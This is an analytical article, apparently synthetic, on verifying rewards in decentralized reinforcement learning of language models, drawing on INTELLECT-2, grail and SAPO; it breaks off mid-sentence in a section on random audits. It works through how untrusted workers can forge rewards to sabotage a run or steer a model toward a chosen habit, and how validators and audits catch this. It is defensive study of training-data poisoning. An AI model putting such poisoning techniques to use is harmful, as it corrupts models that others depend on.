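# Recomputing rewards on trusted nodes in decentralized reinforcement learning

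## How rewards enter training and what a false one does

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a reward check scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the main phase of training on text, mostly to improve their models' skill in mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. In decentralized reinforcement learning, the attempts come from machines that belong to many different people and join the training run over the internet. Nobody vouches for these machines, and some networks pay their owners for what they submit.

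Each attempt has a score, called the reward, which determines whether training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it. A machine that makes an attempt and also reports its reward can report a false one. The most direct remedy is for a machine that the organizers control to recompute the reward from the submitted attempt, without generating the attempt again. How well this protects training, and how much extra work it takes, depend on what the reward is and how training uses it.

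### From prompt to update

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming exercise with tests. The model answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. Each rollout consists of the prompt, every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote in one complete answer, and the output of any tools it used. The rollouts for one prompt form a group. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an analysis of several training runs, gives 8 or 16 as the usual group size and 64 as a setting for harder work, such as writing low-level code for graphics processors.

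The reward check assigns each rollout a number. It may be a fixed program, a trained network that outputs a score (a reward model) or a language model with instructions to grade (an AI judge). A fixed program yields a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that replaces the reward model with a verification function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes typical rewards of this kind. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could find and check it. For competition programming, a compiler and a fixed set of test cases determined the score. The developers did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training, raising the score without a matching gain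 in quality.

INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect organized in 2025, is the run that comes up most often in discussions of untrusted machines. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe it as the first globally distributed reinforcement learning run for a model of 32 billion parameters, with contributors who could join without permission. Its training set held 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 Python exercises. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. A program that passed only some of its tests also earned 0, because partial credit would have rewarded memorizing the public tests. The team also subtracted 0.0003 for each token by which an answer missed a requested length, so an answer 1,000 tokens off lost 0.3. The worked examples below omit this penalty and use only rewards of 0 and 1.

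Training does not use the reward directly. It uses the group advantage, which measures how a rollout did in comparison with the others for the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The formula comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some older methods train a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the estimate, so it doesn't need that network. If all rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and so is σ. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes in its statement of the algorithm. Every advantage is then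 zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

When a rollout's advantage A is positive, the trainer changes the model's weights to make each token in the rollout more probable in its context. A negative advantage makes each token less probable. A larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change in probability. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step of a proof or to a digression. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025), a study of attacks on decentralized GRPO, traces the method's vulnerability to this use of a single number for a whole answer.

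GRPO limits how much one round can change the model. With INTELLECT-2's settings, a token in a favoured rollout is not reinforced further once its probability has risen 20 percent above its value at the start of the round. This limits the effect of a single bad reward but does little against one that is repeated round after round.

### Why strangers generate the rollouts

Decentralized runs divide the work among workers, validators and a trainer. The workers are untrusted and generate rollouts. Validators check what the workers submit and accept or reject it. The trainer updates the model on the accepted rollouts and sends the new weights to the workers, which use them to generate the next rollouts. In INTELLECT-2, the validators and the trainer were trusted nodes, meaning machines run by whoever trains the model or by people answerable to them. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a live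 network that pays its contributors and has the same roles, though the workers are called miners.

Organizers outsource generation because it uses most of the compute. In INTELLECT-2's two main experiments, Jaghouar and colleagues spent about 4.5 times as much compute on inference (running the model to produce text) as on training, a figure they round to four elsewhere in the report. They expect inference's share to grow because harder problems need longer reasoning and more failed attempts for every useful one.

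Generation also held up training in more recent runs inside ordinary data centres. Chen and colleagues gave one run 192 graphics processors for generation and 64 for training, and the trainer still spent 30 percent of the time waiting for rollouts. In another run, with 128 processors on each side, the trainer waited 74 percent of the time, partly because many finished rollouts were useless for training. For 55 percent of the problems, every attempt in the group succeeded, so the advantages were all zero.

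Generation also suits a scattered network because workers don't need to communicate with one another, need less memory than a trainer, and send back only text, which is small compared with the new weights they receive. INTELLECT-2 took 14 minutes on average to send 62 gigabytes of weights to all its workers. A later technique could make these transfers much smaller. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that about 99 percent of stored weights stay the same from one training step to the next, so a compressed list of the changes can be about 79 times smaller than the model.

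Delay also does little harm, at least at small scale. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues trained on rollouts from versions of the model up to four steps old, and rewards rose as they did with fresh rollouts.

It is less obvious where the reward check should run, because it needs both the rollout, which the worker has, and the answer key or tests, which the organizers have. Running it on the worker saves the organizers the expense and means they don't have to execute code that a model wrote. But it also gives control of the score to someone who may benefit from falsifying it.

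### What a dishonest worker can falsify

A forged reward is a reported reward or test result that an honest run of the reward check would not have produced. Forgery can occur at several points.

- The reward number. The worker reports 1 for a wrong answer or 0 for a right one, whatever its own check returned, or without having run the check at all.
- The advantage. If workers compute advantages and send them along with the rewards, a dishonest worker can send values that do not follow from its rewards. The trainer can close this gap by doing the division itself, at the cost of arithmetic on 16 numbers.
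- The test log or exit status. The evidence that a program passed its tests is a text file and an exit status, the number a process leaves behind when it ends (by convention, zero for success). Both sit on the worker's machine, and its owner can write whatever he likes there.
- The reference answer or test files. The reward check runs as designed but on altered material: a different answer key, or tests that any program would pass.
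- The time limit. Test suites stop a program that runs too long. A shorter limit fails programs that are correct but slow, and a longer one passes programs that should have failed.

Altered tests and time limits are difficult to handle because the worker has still run a check and can produce a genuine record of it. An old or overloaded machine will also fail correct programs for exceeding the time limit, even if its owner is honest, and to the trainer this looks the same as fraud.

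A worker that scores its own output must have the answer key, so it can tamper with it. In the setting that Blagoev and colleagues study, every node holds the prompts and the final answers or unit tests. Organizers could prevent this tampering by withholding the answers and tests from workers, but another machine would then have to do the scoring.

None of these forgeries changes the text of the rollout. A worker can run the right model, submit exactly what it wrote and falsify only the score. Decentralized networks put much of their effort into model proofs, which are compact fingerprints of a network's internal activations that let a validator check which model processed a text. A proof can be valid even if the reward is false. INTELLECT-2 ran the models' code on the workers. It required the reported rewards and advantages to fall within set bounds, but a false reward of 1 also falls within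 them.

### Who would want to

The most common motive for submitting false rewards is probably money. Generating a rollout and running a test suite both take processor time, so a worker who skips either can submit more per hour. *SoK* (2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI projects, names free-riding as a core challenge of decentralized training.

The payment rule can strengthen the incentive to cheat. In grail, the weight that determines a miner's pay rises with the fourth power of the miner's share of valid rollouts, so doubling output multiplies that weight by 16 relative to other miners. Templar Research chose the rule so that nobody would gain by splitting one operation into many small identities. The rule rewards any shortcut that validators miss, but it also rewards legitimate engineering: the top miner produced more than 7,000 rollouts in a six-minute window, compared with about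 128 for a single A100 graphics processor running the default software.

Unlike someone who only wants payment, a saboteur wants to damage the model. A rival, a vandal or a disgruntled participant could waste a run's computing budget through reward poisoning, which is the manipulation of reward signals to mislead what a system learns. Researchers have studied such attacks since well before language models were trained on rewards, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists work going back to 2019.

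An attacker who wants to steer the model has a narrower aim, which is to teach it a chosen habit while it otherwise keeps improving. Blagoev and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who takes care not to lower the model's measured performance. Steering is harder to notice than sabotage, because one odd behaviour in a run that improves on schedule may not prompt an investigation, as a stalled run will. False rewards are one tool for this, since they let the attacker favour an answer that would otherwise have scored zero.

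### What one false reward does to a group

Take a hard prompt on which all 16 rollouts are wrong. Scored honestly, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the group has no effect on the model. Now let the worker report a 1 for one of the wrong answers. The mean becomes 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation about 0.242. The forged answer's advantage is (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about +3.87. Each of the other 15 gets (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242, about −0.26. (Software that divides by 15 rather than 16 when it computes the standard deviation gives +3.75 and −0.25.)

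When rewards are either 0 or 1 and k of the G rollouts in a group have reward 1, the advantage simplifies to √((G − k)/k) for each of those k rollouts and −√(k/(G − k)) for each of the rest. The values below use these formulas for groups of 16.

| True state of the group | False report | Honest advantages | Advantages after the false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 wrong | One answer marked right | 0 for all | +3.87 for the marked answer, −0.26 for the other 15 |
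| 16 right | One answer marked wrong | 0 for all | −3.87 for the marked answer, +0.26 for the other 15 |
| 1 right, 15 wrong | The right answer marked wrong | +3.87 right, −0.26 wrong | 0 for all |
| 1 right, 15 wrong | One wrong answer marked right | +3.87 right, −0.26 wrong | +2.65 for the right answer and the forged one, −0.38 for the other 14 |
| 8 right, 8 wrong | All labels swapped | +1 right, −1 wrong | −1 right, +1 wrong |

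The formula gives a forged success its largest value when no other answer in the group succeeds. An honest correct answer in an evenly divided group gets +1, while a lone forged success gets nearly four times that, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is small when almost all the rewards agree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, describes this as a bias of GRPO in favour of prompts that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The bias can be useful with honest data, since a rare success on a hard problem is worth learning from, but it amplifies a forged success on a hard problem in the same way.

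A false reward also gets useless groups past a filter. INTELLECT-2 kept collecting rollouts until it had a full batch with non-zero advantages, and grail discards groups whose rewards are all the same. Both would have dropped the group of 16 wrong answers. A single false reward, either a 1 in that group or a 0 in a group of 16 right answers, turns the group into training data. If a network paid only for groups that pass the filter, participants would have another reason to forge rewards.

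Swapping the labels in a group with eight correct and eight wrong answers does the most thorough damage, because the model then learns to avoid every correct answer and imitate every wrong one. An organizer who monitors the average reward would not notice the swap, because the mean stays at 0.5. The standard deviation is also unchanged, and every reported reward is still an ordinary 0 or 1.

If the trainer computes the advantages itself, a forger gains only a limited advantage by exaggerating a reward. In a group of 16, a reported reward of 100 among zeros gives an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, which is the most any rollout can get, because the standard deviation grows with the reported reward. The exaggeration does harm the other rollouts in the group. Suppose eight answers are right and one of the eight wrong ones claims a reward of 100. The advantage of each right answer drops from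 +1 to about −0.24, so training now discourages them. Limiting the size of reported rewards prevents this harm but none of the cases in the table.

The effect of a false reward also depends on who produced the other rollouts in the group. In some systems, one worker produces all the rollouts for a prompt, so it controls the group's mean and standard deviation as well as its individual rewards. Other systems spread a group over several workers, so a forged reward from one also changes the advantages of honest workers' rollouts. This happens in the fourth row of the table if the right answer came from another worker. Its advantage falls from +3.87 to +2.65, although its own reward is correct.

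The harm to the model depends on how many rewards are false. Each update in INTELLECT-2 drew on 512 rollouts, so a single forged reward was one of 512, and most of the others would have moved the model in a better direction. Occasional false scores of random sign only add noise, and reinforcement learning tolerates a good deal of it. False scores are more dangerous when one worker supplies a large share of the submissions, or when the scores all favour the same kind of answer, because their effects then add up over successive updates instead of cancelling.

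### The cost ratio and a reference rollout

Rerunning the reward check on a trusted node would correct every false number in the table, provided that the rerun gives the result an honest worker would have got. The compute this takes varies enormously with the kind of check. It can be measured by the compute ratio, which is the compute needed to run the reward check once divided by the compute needed to generate the rollout it scores. At a ratio of 0.01, trusted nodes can rescore a hundred rollouts with the compute needed to generate one. At a ratio of 1, rescoring a rollout takes as much compute as generating it, so trusted nodes could generate the rollouts themselves instead.

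As an illustration, the denominator can be estimated for a rollout in which a model with 32 billion parameters writes 6,000 tokens. These figures are INTELLECT-2's model size and the middle of the five target lengths in its main run. Producing a token takes roughly two floating-point operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so the rollout takes 2 × 32 billion × 6,000, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. This estimate leaves out reading the prompt and also attention, the part of the computation that relates each new token to all the earlier ones and grows with the length of the text. One INTELLECT-2 step, with 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for 4,096 such rollouts.

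Operation counts work well for comparing the reward check with text generation when the check is itself a neural network. Unit tests run on CPUs, which cost less per hour than the GPUs that generate text, so comparing them with generation has to be done in money or machine time.

The ratio also affects how much compute the organizers need to rerun every reward. In INTELLECT-2, generation used 4.5 times as much compute as training, so the added compute, as a fraction of what the organizers already use for training, would be 4.5 times the ratio. A ratio of 0.01 would add 4.5 percent, and a ratio of 1 would add 450 percent.

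## The case for rerunning every reward on trusted nodes

A verifiable reward depends only on the text of the rollout and on the task data, which is whatever the reward check compares that text with, such as an answer key or a set of tests. If x is the prompt, y the model's answer and k the task data, then

r = f(x, y, k)

where f is a fixed program. Anyone who has x, y and k can run f and obtain r. A worker that sends a reward along with its rollout is sending a number that the organizers could have computed from the rollout and their own files. They don't have to decide whether to believe it, because they don't need it.

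The tasks in one-covenant's *grail*, the public code repository of the grail network, include logic puzzles called 3-SAT problems. Each has 3 to 10 true-or-false variables and 5 to 20 clauses. Each clause has three terms, each a variable or its negation, and the model must choose values that make at least one term true in every clause. A seed number determines the whole problem, so a validator that knows the seed can rebuild the clauses, read the model's values from its answer and look up at most 60 terms, without an answer key. A mathematics problem does need a key, but usually just one number or expression. A bonus for correct formatting also depends only on the model's text. The experiments in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* combined such a bonus with a reward for correctness.

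Checking which model wrote the text still requires a model proof, but the reward does not depend on who or what wrote the text. A correct answer earns 1 whether it came from the right model, a smaller model or a person.

If trusted nodes rerun the check with their own task data and time limit, a worker gains nothing from these forgeries. An attacker can then influence training only through the rollouts.

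The argument assumes that f has no other inputs. If a score depends on how fast a program ran or what a website returned that day, two honest machines can score the same rollout differently. This rarely happens with answer matching and logic puzzles.

To put this argument into practice, workers can either send rollouts without rewards and let the recipient score them, or report rewards that a validator checks by recomputing them.

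### Scoring on receipt

Blagoev and colleagues describe a decentralized version of GRPO with no central trainer. Each node trains its own model. The nodes exchange answers as plain strings, and each node computes the rewards and group advantages for the answers it receives. Some of the researchers work for Gensyn, a company that develops software for decentralized training.

The work can be divided vertically, with each node choosing prompts and generating the whole group of answers to each, or horizontally, with each node generating part of every group. The experiments used 4 nodes, 32 prompts and 12 answers per prompt, so each node generated 96 answers either way. In the vertical arrangement, these were 12 answers to each of 8 prompts, and in the horizontal one, 3 answers to each of 32. A node in the horizontal arrangement cannot compute a group advantage on its own, because it has only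 3 of the 12 rewards needed for the mean. Some node has to score the answers after they are collected, and the node receiving them is the obvious choice.

Each node in this scheme acts as its own trusted node and computes every reward itself. This duplicates work, since with four nodes the reward check runs four times on every answer, once per node. The attacks that Blagoev and colleagues devised all work through the text of the answers, because the nodes exchange no rewards that an attacker could forge.

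A larger test of receiver-side scoring also comes from Gensyn. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Passamani Andrade et al., 2025) introduced Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization (SAPO), an algorithm in which the nodes may train entirely different models. Before anyone computes a reward, a node broadcasts some of its questions with their reference answers, its own rollouts and a description of how to check them. Each receiving node mixes some of these rollouts with its own, scores them with its local reward check and updates its model. It converts the received rollouts into its own model's tokens and treats them as if that model had written them. SAPO therefore needs no model proofs, and the paper suggests that even people could contribute answers.

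The SAPO experiments trained eight copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters for 2,000 rounds on automatically generated puzzles in arithmetic, logic and pattern recognition. Each puzzle type came with a program that checked answers. In every round, each node trained on eight groups of eight answers, and the experiments varied how many of those groups came from other nodes.

| Own groups per round | Groups from other nodes | Total reward over all nodes and rounds |
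|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 561.79 |
| 6 | 2 | 854.43 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093.31 |
| 2 | 6 | 945.87 |

An even mix of local and outside groups gave 94 percent more reward than no sharing. With six outside groups, performance swung up and down during training, which Amico and colleagues attribute partly to good models learning from the answers of worse ones. Some of the 94 percent gain may come from selection, because nodes discarded groups with zero advantages before drawing from the shared pool, while nodes that trained alone used everything they generated.

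Because the broadcasts contain no rewards, a node must score the groups it receives to filter out the useless ones. With the even mix, the other seven nodes each post 4 groups of 8 answers, for a total of 224 answers per round, and a node that scores them all trains on only 32. Scoring this many answers is practical only when the compute ratio is low.

All eight nodes in the experiment were honest, so it provides little evidence about security. In an open trial with thousands of volunteers' machines, the same kind of model did significantly better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds, while a newer model with 0.6 billion parameters did about equally well either way. Amico and colleagues measured this with their own scoring server, which sent each node a random question and graded the answer. They do not report on cheating in the trial, and they leave filtering rollouts from untrusted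 nodes to future work.

SAPO as defined has a weakness, because the reference answer travels with the rollout. A dishonest node can broadcast a question with a false answer and a set of rollouts, some of which give that answer. A receiver that correctly runs the genuine check f against the forged answer k then gives a wrong answer a reward of 1. Receivers can avoid this by looking up the answer in their own copy of the dataset, as the nodes in Blagoev and colleagues' scheme can. Receiver-side scoring therefore protects training only if the task data comes from a source the receiver trusts.

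### Recomputing and comparing in grail

In grail, workers report their rewards and validators check them. The network was built on Bittensor, a blockchain that tracks participants and pays them in its own token. Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task and rules. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* presents grail as the reinforcement learning platform in a set of three. The other two are for the main phase of training and for renting out computing power.

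Grail divides time into windows of 30 blocks, or about six minutes. A rollout passes through the following steps.

1. **Assignment.** The miner combines the hash of a recent block with a value from drand, a public source of random numbers. The result determines which problems it gets, so it cannot choose ones for which it has prepared answers. A validator can derive the same problems and score them against its own copy of the task data.
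2. **Generation.** The miner downloads the current model and writes 16 answers to each problem. The trainer publishes the sampling settings, such as the maximum length, together with the model.
3. **Proof.** A second graphics processor runs the model over the finished text to compute the model proof. If the proof fails for one answer, the miner drops all 16, because validators reject incomplete groups.
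4. **Upload.** The miner signs the rollouts and places them in shared storage. According to Grail's *Miner Setup*, the file includes each rollout's tokens and proof, the problem's identity, the probability of each token, and the miner's own figures for reward, advantage and success.
5. **Validation.** In the next window, validators examine a sample of the rollouts and set the weights that determine the miners' pay.

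The validators' checks fall into three groups. Structural checks confirm that the file has the right format and that the tokens belong to the model's vocabulary. Environment checks compare the prompt with the one the miner should have received, and the reported reward and success with the values the validator gets by rerunning the reward computation. Model checks test whether the right model produced the text.

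For the model proof, the miner takes the 32 largest internal activations at a token, rounds them on a logarithmic scale and combines them into a four-byte number using random coefficients. The validator repeats the calculation at 16 positions and has to accept nearby values, because different graphics processors give slightly different activations. Templar Research puts the chance of guessing an acceptable value at 0.16 percent per position, which makes guessing all 16 practically impossible. Further checks on the token probabilities catch tricks that the proof misses, such as leaking the answer into the start of a completion.

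The model checks took far more calibration than comparing a final answer with a key would, because that comparison isn't affected by drift between machines. *feat(release): distributed trainer, full SGLang pipeline migration, 5k unique-rollout cap* (erfanMhi, 2026) describes a revision of the proof based on 545 million token positions from six models on three types of graphics processor. The same release set a tolerance of 0.10 for the median deviation in token probabilities, after 430,650 honest trials in which that median never exceeded 0.066.

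Even so, validators have to agree with miners on which problem they are checking, and grail's validators did not always do so. Before the April 2026 release, if a miner dropped a group, the validator's count of the groups was off by one. The validator then compared each prompt with the wrong problem, and the miner failed every prompt check. Validators also used default values when a model arrived without its settings, so they judged every miner by the wrong standard. The release fixed the count, and validators now skip the window when the settings are missing. Both faults affected the data that goes into the check, and either could make an honest miner look like a cheat.

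Grail's validators check only some miners, and only some of each miner's rollouts, so they don't rerun every reward. Templar Research says this sampling is why verification takes little compute. Sampling makes sense for the model checks, since the validator has to run the model over the text. It saves very little compute on mathematics answers, where the reward check is a short comparison.

### The live run and what followed

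Templar Research reports one training run on the live network. Over 100 windows, or about ten hours of network time, the trainer made roughly 320 updates to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, with 7,000 used for training and 500 for validation. Accuracy rose from 12.7 to 47.6 percent on the MATH test set, from 57.9 to 72.2 percent on GSM8K (a set of school-level word problems), and from 7.5 to 25 percent on problems from a 2023 American competition.

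For comparison, Templar Research trained the same model with a standard software library that generated fresh rollouts for every update. The learning curves were close, and the grail model did as well or slightly better on all three tests. The comparison used only one run for each method, although five internal runs with the same settings reached nearly the same final performance.

These results show that a network with reward checks can train a small model about as well as a conventional setup, but not how much the checks contributed. Templar Research did not repeat the run with the reward check switched off or plant a miner that forged rewards, and it does not say how many mismatches the validators found. Forged rewards probably did little damage, since the results closely matched those of the conventional run. The checks may have deterred forgers, the miners may have had little interest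 in forging rewards, or the false rewards may have been too few to matter.

Grail's developers merged the release described above on 9 April 2026. On 10 April, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*, Covenant AI withdrew from Bittensor, where it had run grail as subnet 81. According to BTC-ECHO's German news report *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of exercising far more control over the network than its public image suggests. Covenant also complained that its subnets' token payments had stopped. BTC-ECHO notes that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. It is unclear whether grail has operated anywhere since.

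The complaint about payments matters for security even if it is unjustified. Grail penalizes miners mainly through their income, so the deterrent depends on a token supply that the people training the model may not control.

### Training before validation

In grail's published schedule, the trainer uses rollouts while the validators are still checking them. Suppose a miner generates rollouts between 12:00 and 12:06. From 12:06 to 12:12, the validators check them and the trainer uses them to update the model. At 12:12 the new model goes out to all miners. If the validators discover a forged reward at 12:10, it may already have affected the weights. At the rate of the live run, the trainer makes about three updates in that time.

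Templar Research chose this overlap to keep all the machines busy, and defends it on several grounds. Validators detect incorrect rollouts in the next window and penalize the miner at once. The trainer takes its data from trusted miners, identified by the higher weights they earn through a long record of correct work, so a newcomer cannot immediately feed it false rewards. If a trusted miner cheats, the effect lasts for one window, which did not destabilize learning in Templar Research's experiments. The trainer also has safeguards, such as limits on the size of each update.

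This is a reasonable defence against miners who want money, because a miner with a good record would risk its future income for a small saving in compute. It also helps that three updates are not many. In experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, attackers who supplied a quarter of the answers needed about 20 updates to plant a habit in most of the honest models' output. Their models and settings differed from grail's, so the comparison is only rough.

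The defence is weaker against someone who wants to damage or steer the model and doesn't mind losing the income. The claim that validators catch forgeries in the next window holds only for the rollouts they sample, so a miner that forges a few rewards per window could keep adding false data for some time. Stable learning doesn't rule out steering either. A ban doesn't reverse the updates already made, and Templar Research describes no procedure for returning to an earlier version of the model.

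The project's own descriptions differ on this point. The one-covenant repository describes training as running on "validated rollouts", which would remove the delay if it meant that the trainer waits for each rollout to pass. Templar Research also calls the trainer's data verified, but its detailed schedule has validation and training running at the same time. "Validated" and "verified" may refer to the miner's standing rather than to a check of the particular rollout.

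### Which reward the trainer uses

The harm the delay can do depends on where the trainer gets its rewards. It needs them before validation has finished, because it discards groups with identical rewards and ranks the rest. Templar Research doesn't specify whether the trainer takes them from the miner's file or computes them itself. The April 2026 release gives the trainer a choice of formulas for the advantage, which suggests that it calculates its own advantages instead of using the miner's, but these would still be wrong if the rewards were false.

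If the trainer does use the miner's rewards, a forger could also exploit the ranking. Each window produced three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer could use, so it kept only the highest-ranked groups. The ranking favours groups with high reward per token and varied advantages. A miner that writes all 16 answers in a group could improve the group's chances of selection by keeping the answers short and marking some of them right.

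The permitted difference between the miner's reward and the validator's would also matter. Templar Research requires the two to match but gives no tolerance. (The 0.10 tolerance in the April release applies to token probabilities.) When rewards can only be 0 or 1, any tolerance below 1 requires exact agreement. When they can take values in between, even a small tolerance is dangerous, because the group advantage depends on relative differences. Suppose a group has 16 wrong answers, each with a true reward of 0, and the miner reports 0.01 for one of them. The mean is 0.000625 and the standard deviation about 0.00242, so that answer's advantage is (0.01 − 0.000625) / 0.00242, or about +3.87. A reported reward of 1 would give the same result, apart from the small constant that software adds to the denominator. A validator that accepted differences of up to 0.01 would therefore let through a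 forgery almost as effective as a reported reward of 1.

The trainer can keep miners' false rewards out of its updates by computing every reward itself when the rollouts arrive. For mathematics problems, this requires only the answer key and a short program. The trainer would not have to wait for the validators, who would still check the miners' reported rewards to decide whom to pay. The model checks would still lag a window behind training because they require running the model over the text again.

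## The case for letting workers score their own output under checks

A trainer can check every mathematics answer against a key with almost no compute. Unit tests take more work, because a machine has to set up a sandbox (an isolated place to run code that may be hostile), run the model's program on a series of inputs and wait for it to finish or time out. In INTELLECT-2, a training step used 4,096 rollouts and took the trainer about 21 minutes, so the run used more than three rollouts per second. Workers generated even more than that, because a filter discarded useless groups. If workers run the tests, the load is spread over processors already in the run, and each rollout arrives with its score.

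Scoring on the worker also keeps model-written code off the trusted cluster. A trusted node that reruns tests executes programs sent by untrusted workers. The model usually wrote these programs, but a dishonest worker could submit its own, designed to break out of the sandbox and reach the machines that hold the model's weights. The validator could detect the substitution with a model proof, but only in time if it checks the proof before running the program. When the code runs on the worker that submitted it, an escape mostly harms that worker.

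A network can let workers score their own output without assuming they are honest, because validators can rerun a small random sample of the rewards and punish any worker whose numbers don't match. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *TOPLOC* for checking which model a worker ran. They argue that a worker that can't predict which outputs a validator will check has a reason to be honest about all of them. The same reasoning applies to rewards, as long as validators do rerun some of them.

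### Who computed the rewards in INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 is the main example of this design. In their launch post, Jaghouar and colleagues describe the workers as nodes that generate rollouts and "compute the corresponding rewards", while the validators verify the inference. The workers also ran the programs the model wrote, using a sandbox after a step that cleaned the code. Jaghouar and colleagues considered this enough isolation for simple algorithmic exercises, but expected to need more for tasks that give a program access to a file system.

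The code matches this description. *Peeking Under the Hood of prime-rl* (kevinbdsouza, 2025) goes through the training and inference software file by file, and was produced with the help of OpenAI's o3 model. The inference script computes the rewards and writes them to a data file along with the rollouts. The trainer reads the rewards and advantages from that file and recomputes only the token probabilities. It doesn't reopen the original dataset, so it has no answer key to check the rewards against. The walkthrough isn't reliable in every detail (it wrongly describes the model proof as a reward that controls answer length), but its description of how rewards are handled matches Prime Intellect's own account.

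Letting workers score their own output probably saved a modest amount of processor time in this run. Programming exercises made up about 9 percent of the tasks. If the batches had the same mix, about 370 of the 4,096 rollouts in a step needed unit tests, and the rest needed an answer match. Waiting for a trusted rerun might not have slowed training much either. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that letting rollouts lag four or five steps behind the trainer would hide the time spent on several stages, including the reward check and validation. The security benefit is harder to dismiss, because even one hostile program can do damage.

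### What the validators checked

Like grail, INTELLECT-2 assigned problems to workers so that they couldn't pick easy or familiar ones. It made the selection from a seed:

seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step

A validator can repeat the selection from these values. But the formula contains nothing unpredictable, so a worker can calculate in advance which problems an address will draw at a given step. The worker might then create many addresses and register one that draws convenient problems. Grail uses fresh public randomness, which makes this kind of planning much harder.

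The model proof, also named TOPLOC, works much like grail's. It also uses the largest activations, which rounding differences affect least, but encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The validator recomputes the activations by running the finished text through the model in one pass, which is up to 100 times faster than generating it token by token. In tests on thousands of texts from three models, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. In INTELLECT-2, producing the proofs slowed generation by about 1 percent.

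Validators also checked for shortcuts in how the worker chose tokens. Long answers take more compute to generate, so a worker might cut them short. An answer therefore had to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. Validators also examined the probabilities of the chosen tokens for signs that a smaller model had written the text. A final group of checks confirmed that the trainer could read the file and that every reported number, including rewards and advantages, was within set bounds.

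Validators checked random subsets of the submitted data and usually finished within a minute. If a file failed, they rejected it, and the system removed the worker from the pool and "slashed" it, which in blockchain networks means taking some or all of its deposit. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) describes the same sequence, in which the trainer receives accepted files and senders of invalid files are removed. Faults the validators found therefore never reached the model, whereas grail trains while validation is still running.

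Jaghouar and colleagues do not describe rerunning the reward check, though the validators' software may have done so without their mentioning it. The organizers could have rerun it, since they had the answers and tests and the seed identified each problem. In the published design, however, the bounds are the only check on whether a reward is true.

### Why a bounds check misses a plausible lie

INTELLECT-2's total reward combined correctness with a penalty for missing the requested length:

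total reward = task reward − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

The task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the prompt asks for 4,000 tokens of thinking and the model writes 6,000. The 2,000-token gap lowers the reward by 0.6, so a correct answer scores 0.4 and a wrong one scores −0.6. A worker with a wrong answer can report 0.4, the same reward an honest worker would report for a correct answer of that length. No bound on reported rewards can exclude that value without also rejecting honest work.

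The bounds must also run from about −9 to 1 to admit every honestly computed reward. The maximum length was about 32,000 tokens, and the main run's shortest target was 2,000. A wrong answer with that target that ran to the limit would miss it by about 30,000 tokens and earn −9. Jaghouar and colleagues do not publish the bounds they used.

A validator can do better without running any tests. It has the prompt and the text, so it can count the tokens and recompute the length penalty. For the 6,000-token answer, the total must be either 0.4 or −0.6, and the validator can reject any other value. It needs the reward check to decide between those two, so without that check a worker can still report 0.4 for a wrong answer. This lie is as harmful as any in a run without length penalties. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong and 6,000 tokens long, and the worker reports 0.4 for one of them, that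 answer gets an advantage of about +3.87, the same as a forged 1 among zeros.

The advantages need a separate check, because INTELLECT-2's workers sent those too. Correctly computed advantages always add up to zero within a group. If a validator only checks that each advantage is within a bound, a worker could report +3 for all 16 answers in a group, and training would reinforce all of them. Recomputing the advantages from the rewards would catch this, and it requires neither an answer key nor a sandbox.

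Organizers could also compare workers' success rates, which should be similar among honest workers because the seed assigns problems more or less at random. A worker that reports 80 percent when the others report 50 would stand out, but a careful forger can stay within the normal variation. If the true rate is 50 percent, the rate measured over 1,000 independent answers has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the variation is larger when answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, as they do here. Changing 10 of the 1,000 rewards moves the rate by at most one point, and marking equal numbers of correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct doesn't move it at all.

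### The arithmetic of random audits

An audit settles individual cases by rerunning the reward check on a random sample of rollouts. Suppose trusted nodes rerun a fraction p of them, and workers must report their rewards before they can learn which rollouts are in the sample. Each forgery then escapes with probability 1 − p. The probability of catching at least one of n forgeries is

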